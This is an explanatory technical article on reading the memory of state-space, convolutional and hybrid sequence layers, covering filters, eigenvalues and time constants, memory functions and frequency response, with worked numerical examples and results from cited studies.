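# How to read the memory of state-space and convolutional sequence layers

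## How state-space and convolutional layers carry the past forward

Language models, speech recognisers and models of DNA all work on sequences. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A channel is one place in that list, followed along the whole sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Many layers process each position separately, but a sequence layer's output at one position depends on the inputs at that position and earlier ones.

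Attention, the sequence layer of the Transformer and the most common kind, adds two vectors, a key and a value, to a cache for each token and compares every new token with all the stored keys. The cache grows with the text. A state-space layer instead updates its state with each new input. The state is a vector of fixed length that passes from one position to the next and is the layer's only record of earlier inputs. A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of past inputs, with one weight for each distance back. For a large class of layers, the state-space and convolutional forms describe the same computation.

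Most current language models with such layers also contain some attention, and are called hybrids. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, five open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 training checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives the mix as 80% Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent design described below, and 20% attention layers. Four days later Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as combining sparse attention with linear attention, another name for layers with a fixed-size state. TechNode does not name the exact type of linear attention, but it is probably Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba had previewed the Qwen4 architecture in August with a model that pairs Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, according to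 *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes Granite 4.0 as mainly Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to arrange the layers: Jamba interleaves the two types, Qwen3.5 uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs both types side by side within a block.

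People who study or rely on such a model may want to know how far back a given layer reaches and what it keeps or discards from that span. The context window on a model card is only the maximum input length, so they can't tell from a million-token window what a fixed-size state still holds after a million updates.

### The recurrence and its filter

Take a single channel, so that the input at position t is one number, u_t. The layer keeps a state x_t with N entries and computes an output y_t:

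x_t = A x_(t-1) + B u_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t

A is an N × N matrix that carries the old state over. B is a column of N numbers that writes the input into the state, and C is a row of N numbers that reads the output from it. D is one number that passes the present input straight to the output. Training sets all four. Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives the first three steps:

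| Position | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B u_0 | (CB + D) u_0 |
| 1 | AB u_0 + B u_1 | CAB u_0 + (CB + D) u_1 |
| 2 | A²B u_0 + AB u_1 + B u_2 | CA²B u_0 + CAB u_1 + (CB + D) u_2 |

With every step, each older input picks up one more factor of A. The weight on an input therefore depends only on its lag k, the number of steps since it arrived, and equals C A^k B, with D added at lag 0. The list of these weights is the filter: h_0 = CB + D, h_1 = CAB, h_2 = CA²B and so on. The output is then

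y_t = h_0 u_t + h_1 u_(t-1) + … + h_t u_0

and this sum is what mathematicians call a convolution of the filter with the input. The filter is also the layer's response to an input of a single 1 followed by zeros.

The equality is easy to check when the state has one entry. With A = 0.5, B = C = 1, D = 0 and inputs 3, 0, 2, the recurrence gives the states 3, 1.5 and 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. The filter is 1, 0.5, 0.25, so the convolution gives the same final value, 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75. When the state has many entries, the eigenvalues of A determine how quickly past inputs fade, as 0.5 does here.

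Papers differ in how they index the state. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) lets each input enter the state one step after it arrives, so its filter is C A^(t-1) B at every lag t above zero, with a separate number h_0 at lag zero. Replacing C with CA and D with CB + D puts the recurrence above in this form.

The convolutional form is used in training, when the whole sequence is available at once and a fast Fourier transform can compute the convolution in time proportional to T log T for T tokens. The recurrent form is used in generation, when tokens arrive one at a time, because it needs only the current state. According to Massaroli and colleagues, a state with d entries takes time of order d to generate each further token, however long the text has become. A convolution with no finite state must keep the earlier sequence and sum over it again at each step,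 so the time to generate K new tokens grows with K².

The filter is also easier to interpret than the matrices because it doesn't depend on the coordinates chosen for the state. Massaroli and colleagues point out that changing these coordinates leaves the relation between input and output unchanged, so infinitely many triples A, B, C share one filter. A single entry of x_t is therefore hard to interpret until the coordinates are fixed. Massaroli and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a filter that stops after d weights, which corresponds to a state that lists the last d inputs. Such a layer has perfect recall up to lag d − 1 and none beyond. A filter that fades slowly makes the opposite compromise, with many inputs overlapping in a few numbers.

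### From continuous time to steps

S4, the layer that brought this recurrence into wide use in deep learning, obtains A and B from a system that runs in continuous time:

dx/dt = A_c x + B_c u

The step size Δ is the amount of this continuous time that one token occupies. With no input, the state after a time Δ is exactly e^(ΔA_c) times the old state, so A = e^(ΔA_c). The input's contribution during the step is an integral that depends on the values of u between tokens, which the data don't specify. The zero-order hold assumes that u stays constant over the step, which gives B = A_c⁻¹(e^(ΔA_c) − I)B_c, where I is the identity matrix. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use the simpler B = ΔB_c.

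The two rules give nearly the same B for small steps but different values for large ones. With A_c = −1 and B_c = 1, a step of 0.1 gives A = 0.905, and B is 0.095 under the zero-order hold and 0.1 under the simpler rule. A step of 1 gives A = 0.368, with B at 0.632 and 1. Under both rules, a larger step Δ shrinks the old state more and gives the new input more weight. A fixed layer uses the same learned steps for every token, while Mamba computes a new step for each one, so the amount of the past it keeps can vary from token to token.

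Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, supply a derivation for the simpler rule, which earlier work had adopted as a heuristic, and then replace it. Their rule estimates the integral from both ends of the step instead of one, which adds a third term to the recurrence:

x_t = α_t x_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) u_(t-1) + γ_t B_t u_t

Here α_t is the decay, and β_t and γ_t set how much of the previous and present inputs, respectively, is written to the state. In theory, using both inputs reduces the error within one step from order Δ² to order Δ³, but only if the two ends of the step carry nearly equal weight. Lahoti and colleagues got their best models without imposing this condition. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the extra term, which mixes each pair of neighbouring inputs before they enter the state, than from a closer match to any continuous system. After training, only the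 step-by-step recurrence acts on data, and the continuous system is a way of choosing the recurrence's coefficients. The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) does not use continuous time and learns the recurrence directly.

### Four designs

How much of this description survives in a given layer depends on which of its parts change with the input.

In a fixed state-space layer, A, B, C, D and Δ are constants after training, so the same filters describe the layer on every input. S4, S4D, S5 and the LRU are all fixed layers. S4 uses a structured matrix with complex entries for A, while S4D restricts A to a diagonal matrix. Both give each channel its own state and therefore a single filter. S5 and the LRU feed all channels into one shared state, so every output channel can depend on every input channel, and a full description needs one filter for each pair of input and output channels.

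A long convolution learns the filter itself instead of computing it from matrices. The weights may be a plain list of numbers, or a small neural network may compute each weight h_k from its lag k. Massaroli and colleagues regard such networks as generally able to represent more filters than the state-space form, but without a fixed state size. The layer still applies the same filter to every input, so a reader can plot its memory directly. However, it has no short list of numbers that carries the past, and finding one that does so approximately is a separate problem.

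Gated convolutions such as H3 and Hyena put multiplications around a filter of this sort. The layer computes three signals from its input, q, k and v, multiplies k by v at each position, convolves the product with the long filter, and multiplies the result by q:

y_t = q_t × (h ∗ kv)_t

H3 builds the long filter from a state-space model, and Hyena uses a small network. The filter is the same for every input, but the layer is no longer linear. If the layer adds no constants, q, k and v are each proportional to the input, so doubling the input multiplies the output by eight. The gates control what enters and leaves the memory, but not how fast its contents fade.

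Selective layers give the input that influence as well. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 the current token sets Δ_t, B_t and C_t, and through Δ_t the decay. Unrolling the recurrence still works. The designers of Mamba-2 do it in their blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, where the weight of input j in output i is

C_i A_i A_(i-1) … A_(j+1) B_j

In a fixed layer, the corresponding weight is C A^(i−j) B, which depends only on the lag i−j. In a selective layer, it depends on every token between j and i, so different texts give different weights and there is no single filter to plot. But the matrices became simpler with each generation. Lahoti and colleagues trace the change from S4's structured complex matrix to a diagonal of real numbers in Mamba-1, then to a single number per head in Mamba-2, where a head is a group of channels that share the same decay.

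Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix S_t as its state, which works as a table of values v stored under keys k:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The factor α_t shrinks every entry in the table. The term with β_t removes what the table stored under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. This type of state can discard one item and leave others nearly intact, whereas Mamba-2 can only shrink everything in a head together. Gated DeltaNet uses the same β_t to control both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives each its own control and raises the average score on nine language tests from 52.1 to 53.1.

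| Design | Examples | Constant across inputs | Computed from the input | Record of the past in generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state-space layer | S4, S4D, S5, LRU | A, B, C, D, Δ | Nothing | Fixed-size state |
| Long convolution | Filter as a list or a small network | The filter | Nothing | Earlier inputs, as far as the filter reaches |
| Gated convolution | H3, Hyena | The long filter | Factors before and after the filter | State in H3, earlier signals in Hyena |
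| Selective layer | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet | The maps that produce the parameters | Writing, reading and decay | Fixed-size state |

### The parts of a block

In a model, the recurrence is always part of a larger block, and the block's other parts also affect what the memory receives and what happens to its output.

In a Mamba block, each token's vector first goes through a projection, a matrix that mixes its channels and usually makes it wider. A short convolution then computes, in each channel, a learned weighted sum of the present input and a few before it. The result feeds the state-space memory. A second branch of the projection skips the memory and forms the gate, which multiplies the memory's output channel by channel and can reduce any channel to near zero. Normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size before the block and, in many designs, again near the gate. A last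 projection returns the vector to its original width. The residual path then adds the block's original input, so the present token reaches the next block even if the memory contributes nothing.

*Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark that compares architectures at small scale, uses a Mamba layer with 128 inner channels, 16 state entries per channel and a short convolution of width 4. The layer's state holds 128 × 16 = 2,048 numbers, which keep a blurred summary of the past. The short convolution also stores the last three inputs of each channel exactly, which takes another 384 numbers. Measuring how a whole block responds to recent tokens therefore captures the effects of both memories together.

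Designers can move a function from one of these parts to another. Lahoti and colleagues tested this in models with 440 million parameters, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Their full Mamba-3, which has no short convolution, scored 15.72, and adding one worsened this slightly to 15.85. Removing both the two-ended discretisation and the constants that Mamba-3 adds to B and C raised perplexity to 16.68. The recurrence had taken over the mixing of neighbouring tokens from the short convolution, so an analysis of the decay alone would miss it.

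Mamba-3 alternates its memory blocks with small networks that process each position separately. The Mamba-2 models in *CHASE* (2026) omit these networks because the Mamba-2 block already mixes channels in its own projections.

### One layer's memory and the model's memory

Only the first layer of a model receives individual tokens. Each later layer receives vectors into which the layers below have already mixed earlier tokens, so the distance information can travel adds up across layers. If every state in a 24-layer model emptied after a single step, leaving only the short convolutions of width 4, each layer would reach three positions back and the whole stack 72. Similarly, a layer whose state fades within ten steps may carry information about a word from hundreds of tokens ago if a lower layer keeps putting that information into its input. A state can also retain information for thousands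 of steps without any later layer using it.

Parts outside the recurrence can change what a model recalls. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter hybrids, with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer, on texts of about 2,000 tokens. They then tested whether the models could find a planted item in texts twice that long. The standard hybrid succeeded in 36.2% of cases on the easiest version of the task and 9.4% on the next. A hybrid with an extra normalisation step before the gate succeeded in 100% and 96%. Both models used the same form of recurrence, but they were trained separately, so their learned values differed. On one test of extracting facts from documents, however, the extra step lowered the score from 65.9 to 52.4.

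In hybrid models, the gap between what a layer stores and what the whole model can use widens, because attention provides a second way to access earlier tokens. Afendulev and colleagues tested the two separately in Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba layers. After the model read a context, they kept either the attention cache or the recurrent states, reset the other, and then posed a question. With only the attention cache, the models retained 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an element in a list, but they scored zero with only the recurrent states. When the task was to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language, the recurrent states alone preserved 70–80% of normal performance and the attention cache alone about 1%.

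Resetting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could cause some of the collapse. Another experiment therefore combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from another, so that both halves came from ordinary reading. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

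A recurrent state can support exact recall. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, a Mamba-2 model with no attention found the planted item in the easiest task 99.6% of the time at 2,048 tokens, though it scored well below a Transformer at extracting facts from web pages (30.7 against 48.9). The tasks and models differ from those of Afendulev and colleagues, so the comparison is loose, but the results fit the idea that when a recurrent layer is trained beside attention, attention handles exact lookup and the layer's state is used for other things.

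The errors partly show what the recurrent state keeps instead. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models running on recurrent states alone tended to report that the absent word "sleep" had been in it, because the states had kept the topic but lost the individual words. Running on the attention cache alone, the models correctly said "sleep" had not been in the list. A model can also retain information without using it. With only the attention cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language and still reply in English.

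## Modes, eigenvalues and time constants of a fixed layer

Every weight in a fixed layer's filter comes from the same matrix A, raised to a power equal to the lag. If A splits into parts that evolve independently, a short list of numbers describes the whole filter, however many lags it covers.

### The filter as a sum of modes

An eigenvector of A is a state that A only rescales. Without new input, a layer in that state stays in it, and each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ. If A has N independent eigenvectors, they can form the columns of a matrix V, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a second matrix Λ, so that A = VΛV⁻¹. In the product A × A × … × A each inner V⁻¹V cancels, which leaves A^k = VΛ^kV⁻¹. The filter then becomes

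h_k = C A^k B = (CV) Λ^k (V⁻¹B) = r_1 λ_1^k + r_2 λ_2^k + … + r_N λ_N^k

with D added at lag 0 as before. Each term is one mode. Its residue r_n is the n-th entry of V⁻¹B, which sets how strongly the input writes the mode, times the n-th entry of CV, which sets how strongly the output reads it. In S4D the matrix A is already diagonal, so the residue is simply C_n B_n, the form that Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, use. A layer that writes a mode ten times as strongly and reads it a tenth as strongly has the same filter.

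According to *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026), a fixed matrix A can retain stored content, let it decay, make it oscillate or delay it by a set number of steps. A single eigenvalue can produce any of the first three behaviors, but a delay needs several modes working together.

### From eigenvalues to steps

After k steps a mode has shrunk by a factor of |λ|^k. Setting this factor to 1/e, about 37%, gives the time constant, and setting it to one half gives the half-life:

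time constant = −1 / ln|λ|

half-life = −ln 2 / ln|λ|

| Size of eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | Practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69.0 | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 692.8 | 90.5% |

An eigenvalue λ with magnitude close to 1 has a time constant of roughly 1/(1 − |λ|). On a plot of eigenvalue magnitudes from 0 to 1, the differences that matter most for long memory therefore all fall between 0.99 and 1. A plot of time constants on a logarithmic scale is easier to read.

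Layers such as S4D store continuous-time eigenvalues −α + iω, which become e^(−αΔ + iωΔ) after discretisation with step size Δ. The time constant is then 1/(αΔ) steps, so it depends on Δ as well as the stored eigenvalue. Two common initialisations, S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin, set α to 1/2 for every mode, so all modes of a channel start training with the same time constant of 2/Δ steps. This is 2,000 steps for Δ = 0.001 and 20 steps for Δ = 0.1.

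The imaginary part ω produces oscillation. When A has only real entries, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, ρe^(iθ) and ρe^(−iθ), and their residues are conjugates too, |r|e^(iφ) and |r|e^(−iφ). The imaginary parts cancel in the sum, leaving

2|r| ρ^k cos(θk + φ)

This is a wave with a period of 2π/θ steps inside an envelope that shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. For ρ = 0.99, φ = 0 and a period of 20 steps, the weight at lag 10 is −0.90 times the weight at lag 0, so the pair subtracts inputs half a period back from recent ones. The weight at lag 20 is 0.82 times the weight at lag 0. S4D implementations usually store one member of each pair and take the real part of the result, so each stored complex eigenvalue represents two modes.

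Solozabal and colleagues point out that Δ multiplies both α and ω, so changing the step size changes decay and oscillation together. In S4D-Lin, mode n has frequency ω = πn, so its period is 2/(nΔ) steps and it completes n cycles within one time constant. Training can shorten or lengthen a mode's memory by changing Δ, but the number of cycles per time constant stays the same unless α or ω also changes.

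### A fast mode and a slow mode

Consider a layer with a fast mode, with eigenvalue 0.9 and residue 1, and a slow mode, with eigenvalue 0.99 and residue 0.01. Its filter is

h_k = 0.9^k + 0.01 × 0.99^k

| Lag | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.0090 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.0082 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0037 |

The energy of a mode is the sum of its squared weights over all lags, which is r²/(1 − λ²) for a real eigenvalue. It is 5.26 for the fast mode and 0.005 for the slow one, about a thousandth as much. The slow mode is hardly visible in a plot of the filter, which falls below half its initial height at lag 7 with or without that mode. But the weights of the two modes are equal where 1.1^k = 100, at a lag of 48.3. From lag 49 on, the slow mode is larger, and at lag 100 it is about 140 times the size of the fast one. The slow mode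 therefore carries nearly everything the layer passes on from more than 50 steps back.

The slow mode's importance also depends on the input. If the input is constant, each mode's contributions over all lags add up to r/(1 − λ), which is 10 for the fast mode and 1 for the slow one. The slow mode then supplies an eleventh of the output, far more than its share of the energy. Any ranking of modes for removal therefore depends on which lags and inputs matter.

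The eigenvalues alone, 0.9 and 0.99, do not show this. Swapping the residues leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but makes the slow mode dominate from the start. An eigenvalue of 0.999 with a residue of zero adds a time constant of 1,000 steps to the list but has no effect on the output. The eigenvalues show which time scales are available to a layer, but the residues are needed to tell which of them it uses.

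### Coordinates of the state

Eigenvalues and residues, like the filter, don't depend on the coordinates chosen for the state. Replacing x with T⁻¹x, for any invertible matrix T, turns A into T⁻¹AT, B into T⁻¹B and C into CT. The eigenvalues stay the same, and T cancels out of every residue.

Even in a diagonal layer, where each state entry belongs to one mode, the scale of an entry is arbitrary. Doubling B_n and halving C_n doubles the entry without changing the output. A heat map of the state in a trained S4D layer therefore compares quantities in different units. Multiplying each entry by its C_n puts them all in the units of the output.

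S4's initial state matrix, known as HiPPO, makes each state entry a coefficient in a polynomial approximation of the input so far. Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) note in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* that S4D's diagonal initialization lacks such an interpretation.

### Growth before decay

A normal matrix is one whose eigenvectors can all be chosen at right angles to each other. If A is normal and all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, the state shrinks at every step without input. With a non-normal matrix, the state can grow for a while first, even though every eigenvalue is stable, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains. A state with two entries is enough to show it:

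A = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.8], B = [0; 1], C = [1, 0]

where semicolons separate rows. The input enters the second entry, which feeds the first, and the output reads only the first. The filter is

h_k = 10 × 0.9^k − 10 × 0.8^k

The layer's kernel starts at 0, reaches 1 at lag 1, peaks at 2.69 at lag 6 and falls back below 1 at lag 22. The delay comes from the residues, 10 and −10, which make the two modes cancel at lag 0. The cancellation weakens because one mode decays faster than the other. A reader who knew only the eigenvalues would wrongly expect the newest input to count most and every weight to halve within seven steps.

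A diagonal layer with B = [1; 1] and C = [10, −10] has the same filter, but both entries of its state only shrink. A change of coordinates can therefore remove the growth in the state without changing the rise in the filter. So a growing state in a recording of a model does not by itself show that the layer's output depends more on the past.

The eigenvalues of non-normal matrices are also sensitive to small changes in the entries. Changing the lower-left entry of the matrix above from 0 to 0.02 moves its eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.0 and 0.7, so one mode no longer fades. In a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.8, only a change of size 0.1 or more could stop a mode from fading. *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats the size of the smallest such change as a distance to instability. For a normal matrix, this distance equals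 one minus the size of the largest eigenvalue, but for a strongly non-normal one it can be much smaller.

The HiPPO matrix is an extreme case of a non-normal A. In continuous time it is triangular, so its exact eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, −3 and so on. According to Yu and colleagues, computing its eigenvectors becomes exponentially more sensitive to error as the state grows, until the computed eigenvalues are meaningless. They added a small perturbation to the matrix before diagonalising it. The new eigenvalues did not approximate the old ones, yet the layer's response to any frequency changed by at most about (2 ln n + 4)ε in suitably scaled units, where n is the state size and ε the size of the perturbation. On the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements, models that started from the perturbed matrix averaged 86.6%, against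 86.1% for S4. Two layers with very different eigenvalues can therefore have nearly the same filter, so when A is far from normal, it is safer to compare filters than eigenvalues.

### Repeated eigenvalues

Two modes that nearly cancel can also have nearly equal eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.9 − ε and residues 1/ε and −1/ε, the filter approaches k × 0.9^(k−1) as ε shrinks. In the limit the two eigenvectors merge into one, so A no longer has enough eigenvectors for the modal form. The closest A can get to diagonal form then contains a Jordan block, with the repeated eigenvalue on its diagonal and ones just above it.

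An appendix to *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016), which uses powers of such a block for Markov chains, shows that each entry of the kth power is λ^k times a polynomial in k whose degree is at most the number of repeats minus one. Dadwal's abstract *The Illusion of State*, on the ICML 2026 website, applies this to state-space layers and finds that their memory decays as k^(m−1) ρ^k, where ρ is the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue and m is the size of the dominant Jordan block.

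For ρ = 0.9 and m = 2, the filter k × 0.9^(k−1) rises from 1 at lag 1 to 3.87 at lags 9 and 10. At lag 50 it is still 0.29, about 56 times the weight of a simple mode with eigenvalue 0.9. The exponential factor eventually dominates, but before then the half-life formula greatly underestimates how far back the layer reaches.

A state that lists the last N inputs has a matrix with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is a single Jordan block, transposed from the usual form, and its eigenvalues are all zero. The formulas therefore give it a time constant of zero, even though the state recalls those N inputs perfectly.

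In tests by Dadwal, matrices with Jordan blocks substantially improved associative recall, the task of returning the item stored with a given key, but did worse on formal languages that require counting. The abstract gives no sizes for these effects. S4D, S5 and the LRU can't contain a Jordan block because their A is diagonal, so two equal eigenvalues in one of their channels act as a single mode whose residue is the sum of the two. These layers can approximate a Jordan block with nearly equal eigenvalues and large residues that cancel. Such pairs are best examined together, because each mode looks important on its own but their sum may be small at short lags.

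### The memory function

The filter describes the past inputs that the layer's output uses. The memory function describes what the state contains, whether or not the output uses it. For each delay τ it measures how well the best possible linear readout w can rebuild the input from τ steps ago:

M(τ) = 1 − min_w E[(u_(t−τ) − w·x_t)²] / E[u²]

The inputs are random and independent, so no input can be guessed from its neighbours. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means none. This quantity is also called memory capacity at lag τ.

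For a single real mode with eigenvalue λ, the memory function at lag τ is M(τ) = (1 − λ²)λ^(2τ). With an eigenvalue of 0.9, it starts at 0.19 and falls to 0.023 at lag 10. With 0.99, it starts at 0.020 and falls only to 0.016 at lag 10. Both functions sum to 1 over all lags. *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) shows that, under mild conditions, the sum for a layer with state size N is N, so a layer of a given size can recall a few inputs accurately or many inputs poorly.

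Ballarin and colleagues also prove that M(τ) doesn't depend on B if the input reaches every mode and the eigenvalues are distinct. It doesn't depend on C either, because the definition replaces C with the best readout. The layer with a fast and a slow mode has M(0) = 0.21 and M(50) = 0.01 whether the slow mode's residue is 0.01 or 1. So the memory function, like the eigenvalues, shows what a layer could use.

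M(τ) captures the combined memory of the modes, which their individual time constants miss. *Memory of recurrent networks* gives the example of a ring of N entries in which each step passes every entry to its neighbour and multiplies it by ρ. The eigenvalues all have size ρ and are evenly spaced around a circle. For the first N lags, M(τ) is 1 − ρ^(2N), so with 50 entries and ρ = 0.9 a readout can recover the last 50 inputs almost perfectly, although every mode has a time constant of 9.5 steps. But the oldest of these inputs has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size, so the readout must multiply it by about 175 to restore it, which also multiplies any rounding error in that entry by 175.

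In practice, the memory function comes from a simulation. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, fed a layer random numbers between −1 and 1, discarded an initial stretch and collected the states from 1,024 steps in a matrix X. For each delay they then fitted a linear regression from the states to the delayed inputs U_τ and computed the share of variance it explained:

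M(τ) = U_τᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀU_τ / U_τᵀU_τ

A regression on a finite sample always finds some correlation by chance. Ballarin and colleagues put this bias at roughly the state size divided by the number of samples, or 0.03 for 32 state entries and 1,024 steps. To remove it, the 2025 study repeated the regression 20 times with shuffled inputs and took the highest value at each delay. It then set the unshuffled value to zero from the first delay at which it fell below 1.2 times this level. The procedure is cautious enough to erase real memory if a layer spreads it thinly. A layer that spread its total memory of 32 evenly over 1,024 delays would score about 0.03 at each, which is below the cut-off.

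An exact formula needs only the eigenvalues, but it is numerically unstable. For S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin it produced values far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the study relied on simulation. Ballarin and colleagues argue that many published differences in total memory between linear networks are artefacts of similar rounding problems, since the true total is N in nearly every case. The 2025 study nevertheless counts a higher measured total as an advantage of the S4D starting points. There is some reason for this, because a real layer also computes with limited precision and can't use information that only an exact calculation could recover. But the relevant precision is the one the model runs at, which is often lower than the double precision common in such analyses.

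Noise in the input also reduces total memory. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *How noise affects memory in linear recurrent networks*, find that in a very large network, noise that is independent from step to step and has r times the power of the input leaves 1/(1 + r) of the total. Noise that is predictable from its own past reduces the total less.

### Spectra before and after training

*Memory Determines Learning Direction* compares five sets of starting eigenvalues for S4D on the Long Range Arena, with six training runs for each. The sets are S4D-Inv, S4D-Lin, the eigenvalues of random matrices, evenly spaced real eigenvalues ("linear"), and complex pairs with evenly spaced magnitudes ("step"). Before training, S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin had the longest memory functions.

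The study plots eigenvalues before and after training for Pathfinder, a task in which the model receives an image pixel by pixel and must decide whether a path connects two points. Their magnitudes started close to 1 and stayed there. Training lengthened the memory functions, but those of the random, linear and step versions were still shorter after training than those of S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin before it. The eigenvalues look stable partly because of the plot's scale, on which a move from 0.995 to 0.998 is almost invisible even though it raises the time constant from 200 to 500 steps. The memory functions are firmer evidence that the changes were modest. For each layer, the study reports the highest value among the channels at each delay, so one channel with a long memory can determine the curve, but averaging over channels gave the same ordering.

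Guan and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's weights. For a single layer with random inputs and fixed eigenvalues, they show that the memory function M(τ) determines how strongly the target's dependence on the input τ steps ago affects the gradient. If M(τ) is zero, an error that depends on that input produces no useful correction. Training therefore cannot directly create memory at a lag where none exists, although changes made for other lags may happen to create it.

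This led them to keep the eigenvalues fixed throughout training. The table gives the best accuracy from six runs, in per cent.

| Task | S4D-Inv, learned | S4D-Inv, fixed | Linear, learned | Linear, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | 53.0 |
| Text | 85.3 | 85.7 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| Image | 86.4 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Pathfinder | 91.0 | 89.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
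| PathX | 92.2 | 93.2 | 82.0 | 66.9 |

From the S4D-Inv start, fixed eigenvalues did better than learned ones on four tasks and worse on two, mostly by about a point or less. From the linear start, learning the eigenvalues helped on every task, by as much as 15 points on PathX, a version of Pathfinder with longer sequences. Learning the eigenvalues can thus help when their starting values are poor. A longer initial memory didn't always go with better results, since the linear start beat S4D-Inv on Retrieval when the eigenvalues were learned.

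The study also concludes that S4 and S4D are equivalent because they share eigenvalues and the memory function depends only on them. A diagonal layer with S4's eigenvalues would have S4's memory function. But S4 is initialized with the HiPPO matrix, whose eigenvalues are real and range from −1 to −N, whereas S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin are initialized with complex eigenvalues that all have real part −1/2. Yu and colleagues prove that a closely related diagonal initialization, which drops part of the HiPPO matrix, gives nearly the same output as S4 on any given smooth input once the state is large enough. At every state size, however, the two layers' outputs differ substantially on some inputs.

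## Frequency response of trained filters

A filter with many oscillating modes is hard to interpret lag by lag, because the waves overlap. A Fourier transform separates them by frequency. It turns the filter h_0, h_1, h_2, … into the frequency response

H(θ) = h_0 + h_1 e^(−iθ) + h_2 e^(−2iθ) + …

If the input to a channel is a wave, cos(θt), the output is a wave of the same frequency once the effect of the empty starting state has faded. The output wave is |H(θ)| times as large and is shifted along the sequence by an amount that depends on the phase of H(θ). Any input is a sum of such waves, so a plot of |H(θ)| shows which frequencies the layer strengthens and which it suppresses.

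Dividing θ by 2π gives the frequency in cycles per step. An input with frequency 0 is constant, one with frequency 0.25 repeats every four tokens, and one with frequency 0.5 changes sign at every token. This is the highest frequency a sequence of tokens can represent, because a wave of 0.6 cycles per step takes the same values at every token as one of 0.4, an effect called aliasing.

### One peak per mode

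Inserting the sum of modes into H(θ) leaves a geometric series for each mode, which adds up to

H(θ) = D + r_1 / (1 − λ_1 e^(−iθ)) + … + r_N / (1 − λ_N e^(−iθ))

Solozabal and colleagues derive this form for S4D. For an eigenvalue of size ρ and angle φ, the denominator is smallest at θ = φ, where it equals 1 − ρ. Each mode therefore adds a peak at φ/2π cycles per step with height |r|/(1 − ρ). The peak's width, measured between the points where the squared response is half its maximum, is roughly (1 − ρ)/π cycles per step.

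| Size of eigenvalue | Half-life (steps) | Height for residue 1 | Width (cycles per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.0032 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.00032 |

A long-lived mode has a tall, narrow peak, at whatever frequency it occurs. Narrow peaks are easy to miss. A Fourier transform of the first 256 lags gives values 0.0039 cycles apart, about 12 times the width of the peak in the last row. Peaks of different modes can also overlap and partly cancel, so a bump in the total response may not correspond to a single eigenvalue.

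### Low-pass, band-pass and high-pass

A low-pass filter, such as a running average, mainly passes slow changes in the input, while a high-pass filter mainly passes fast ones. For example, a high-pass filter that subtracts the previous input from the present one has a gain of 0 for a constant input and 2 for an input that alternates in sign. A band-pass filter favours a range of frequencies in between, such as those near one cycle every four tokens, which is how often the pattern repeats in a list of four-token items.

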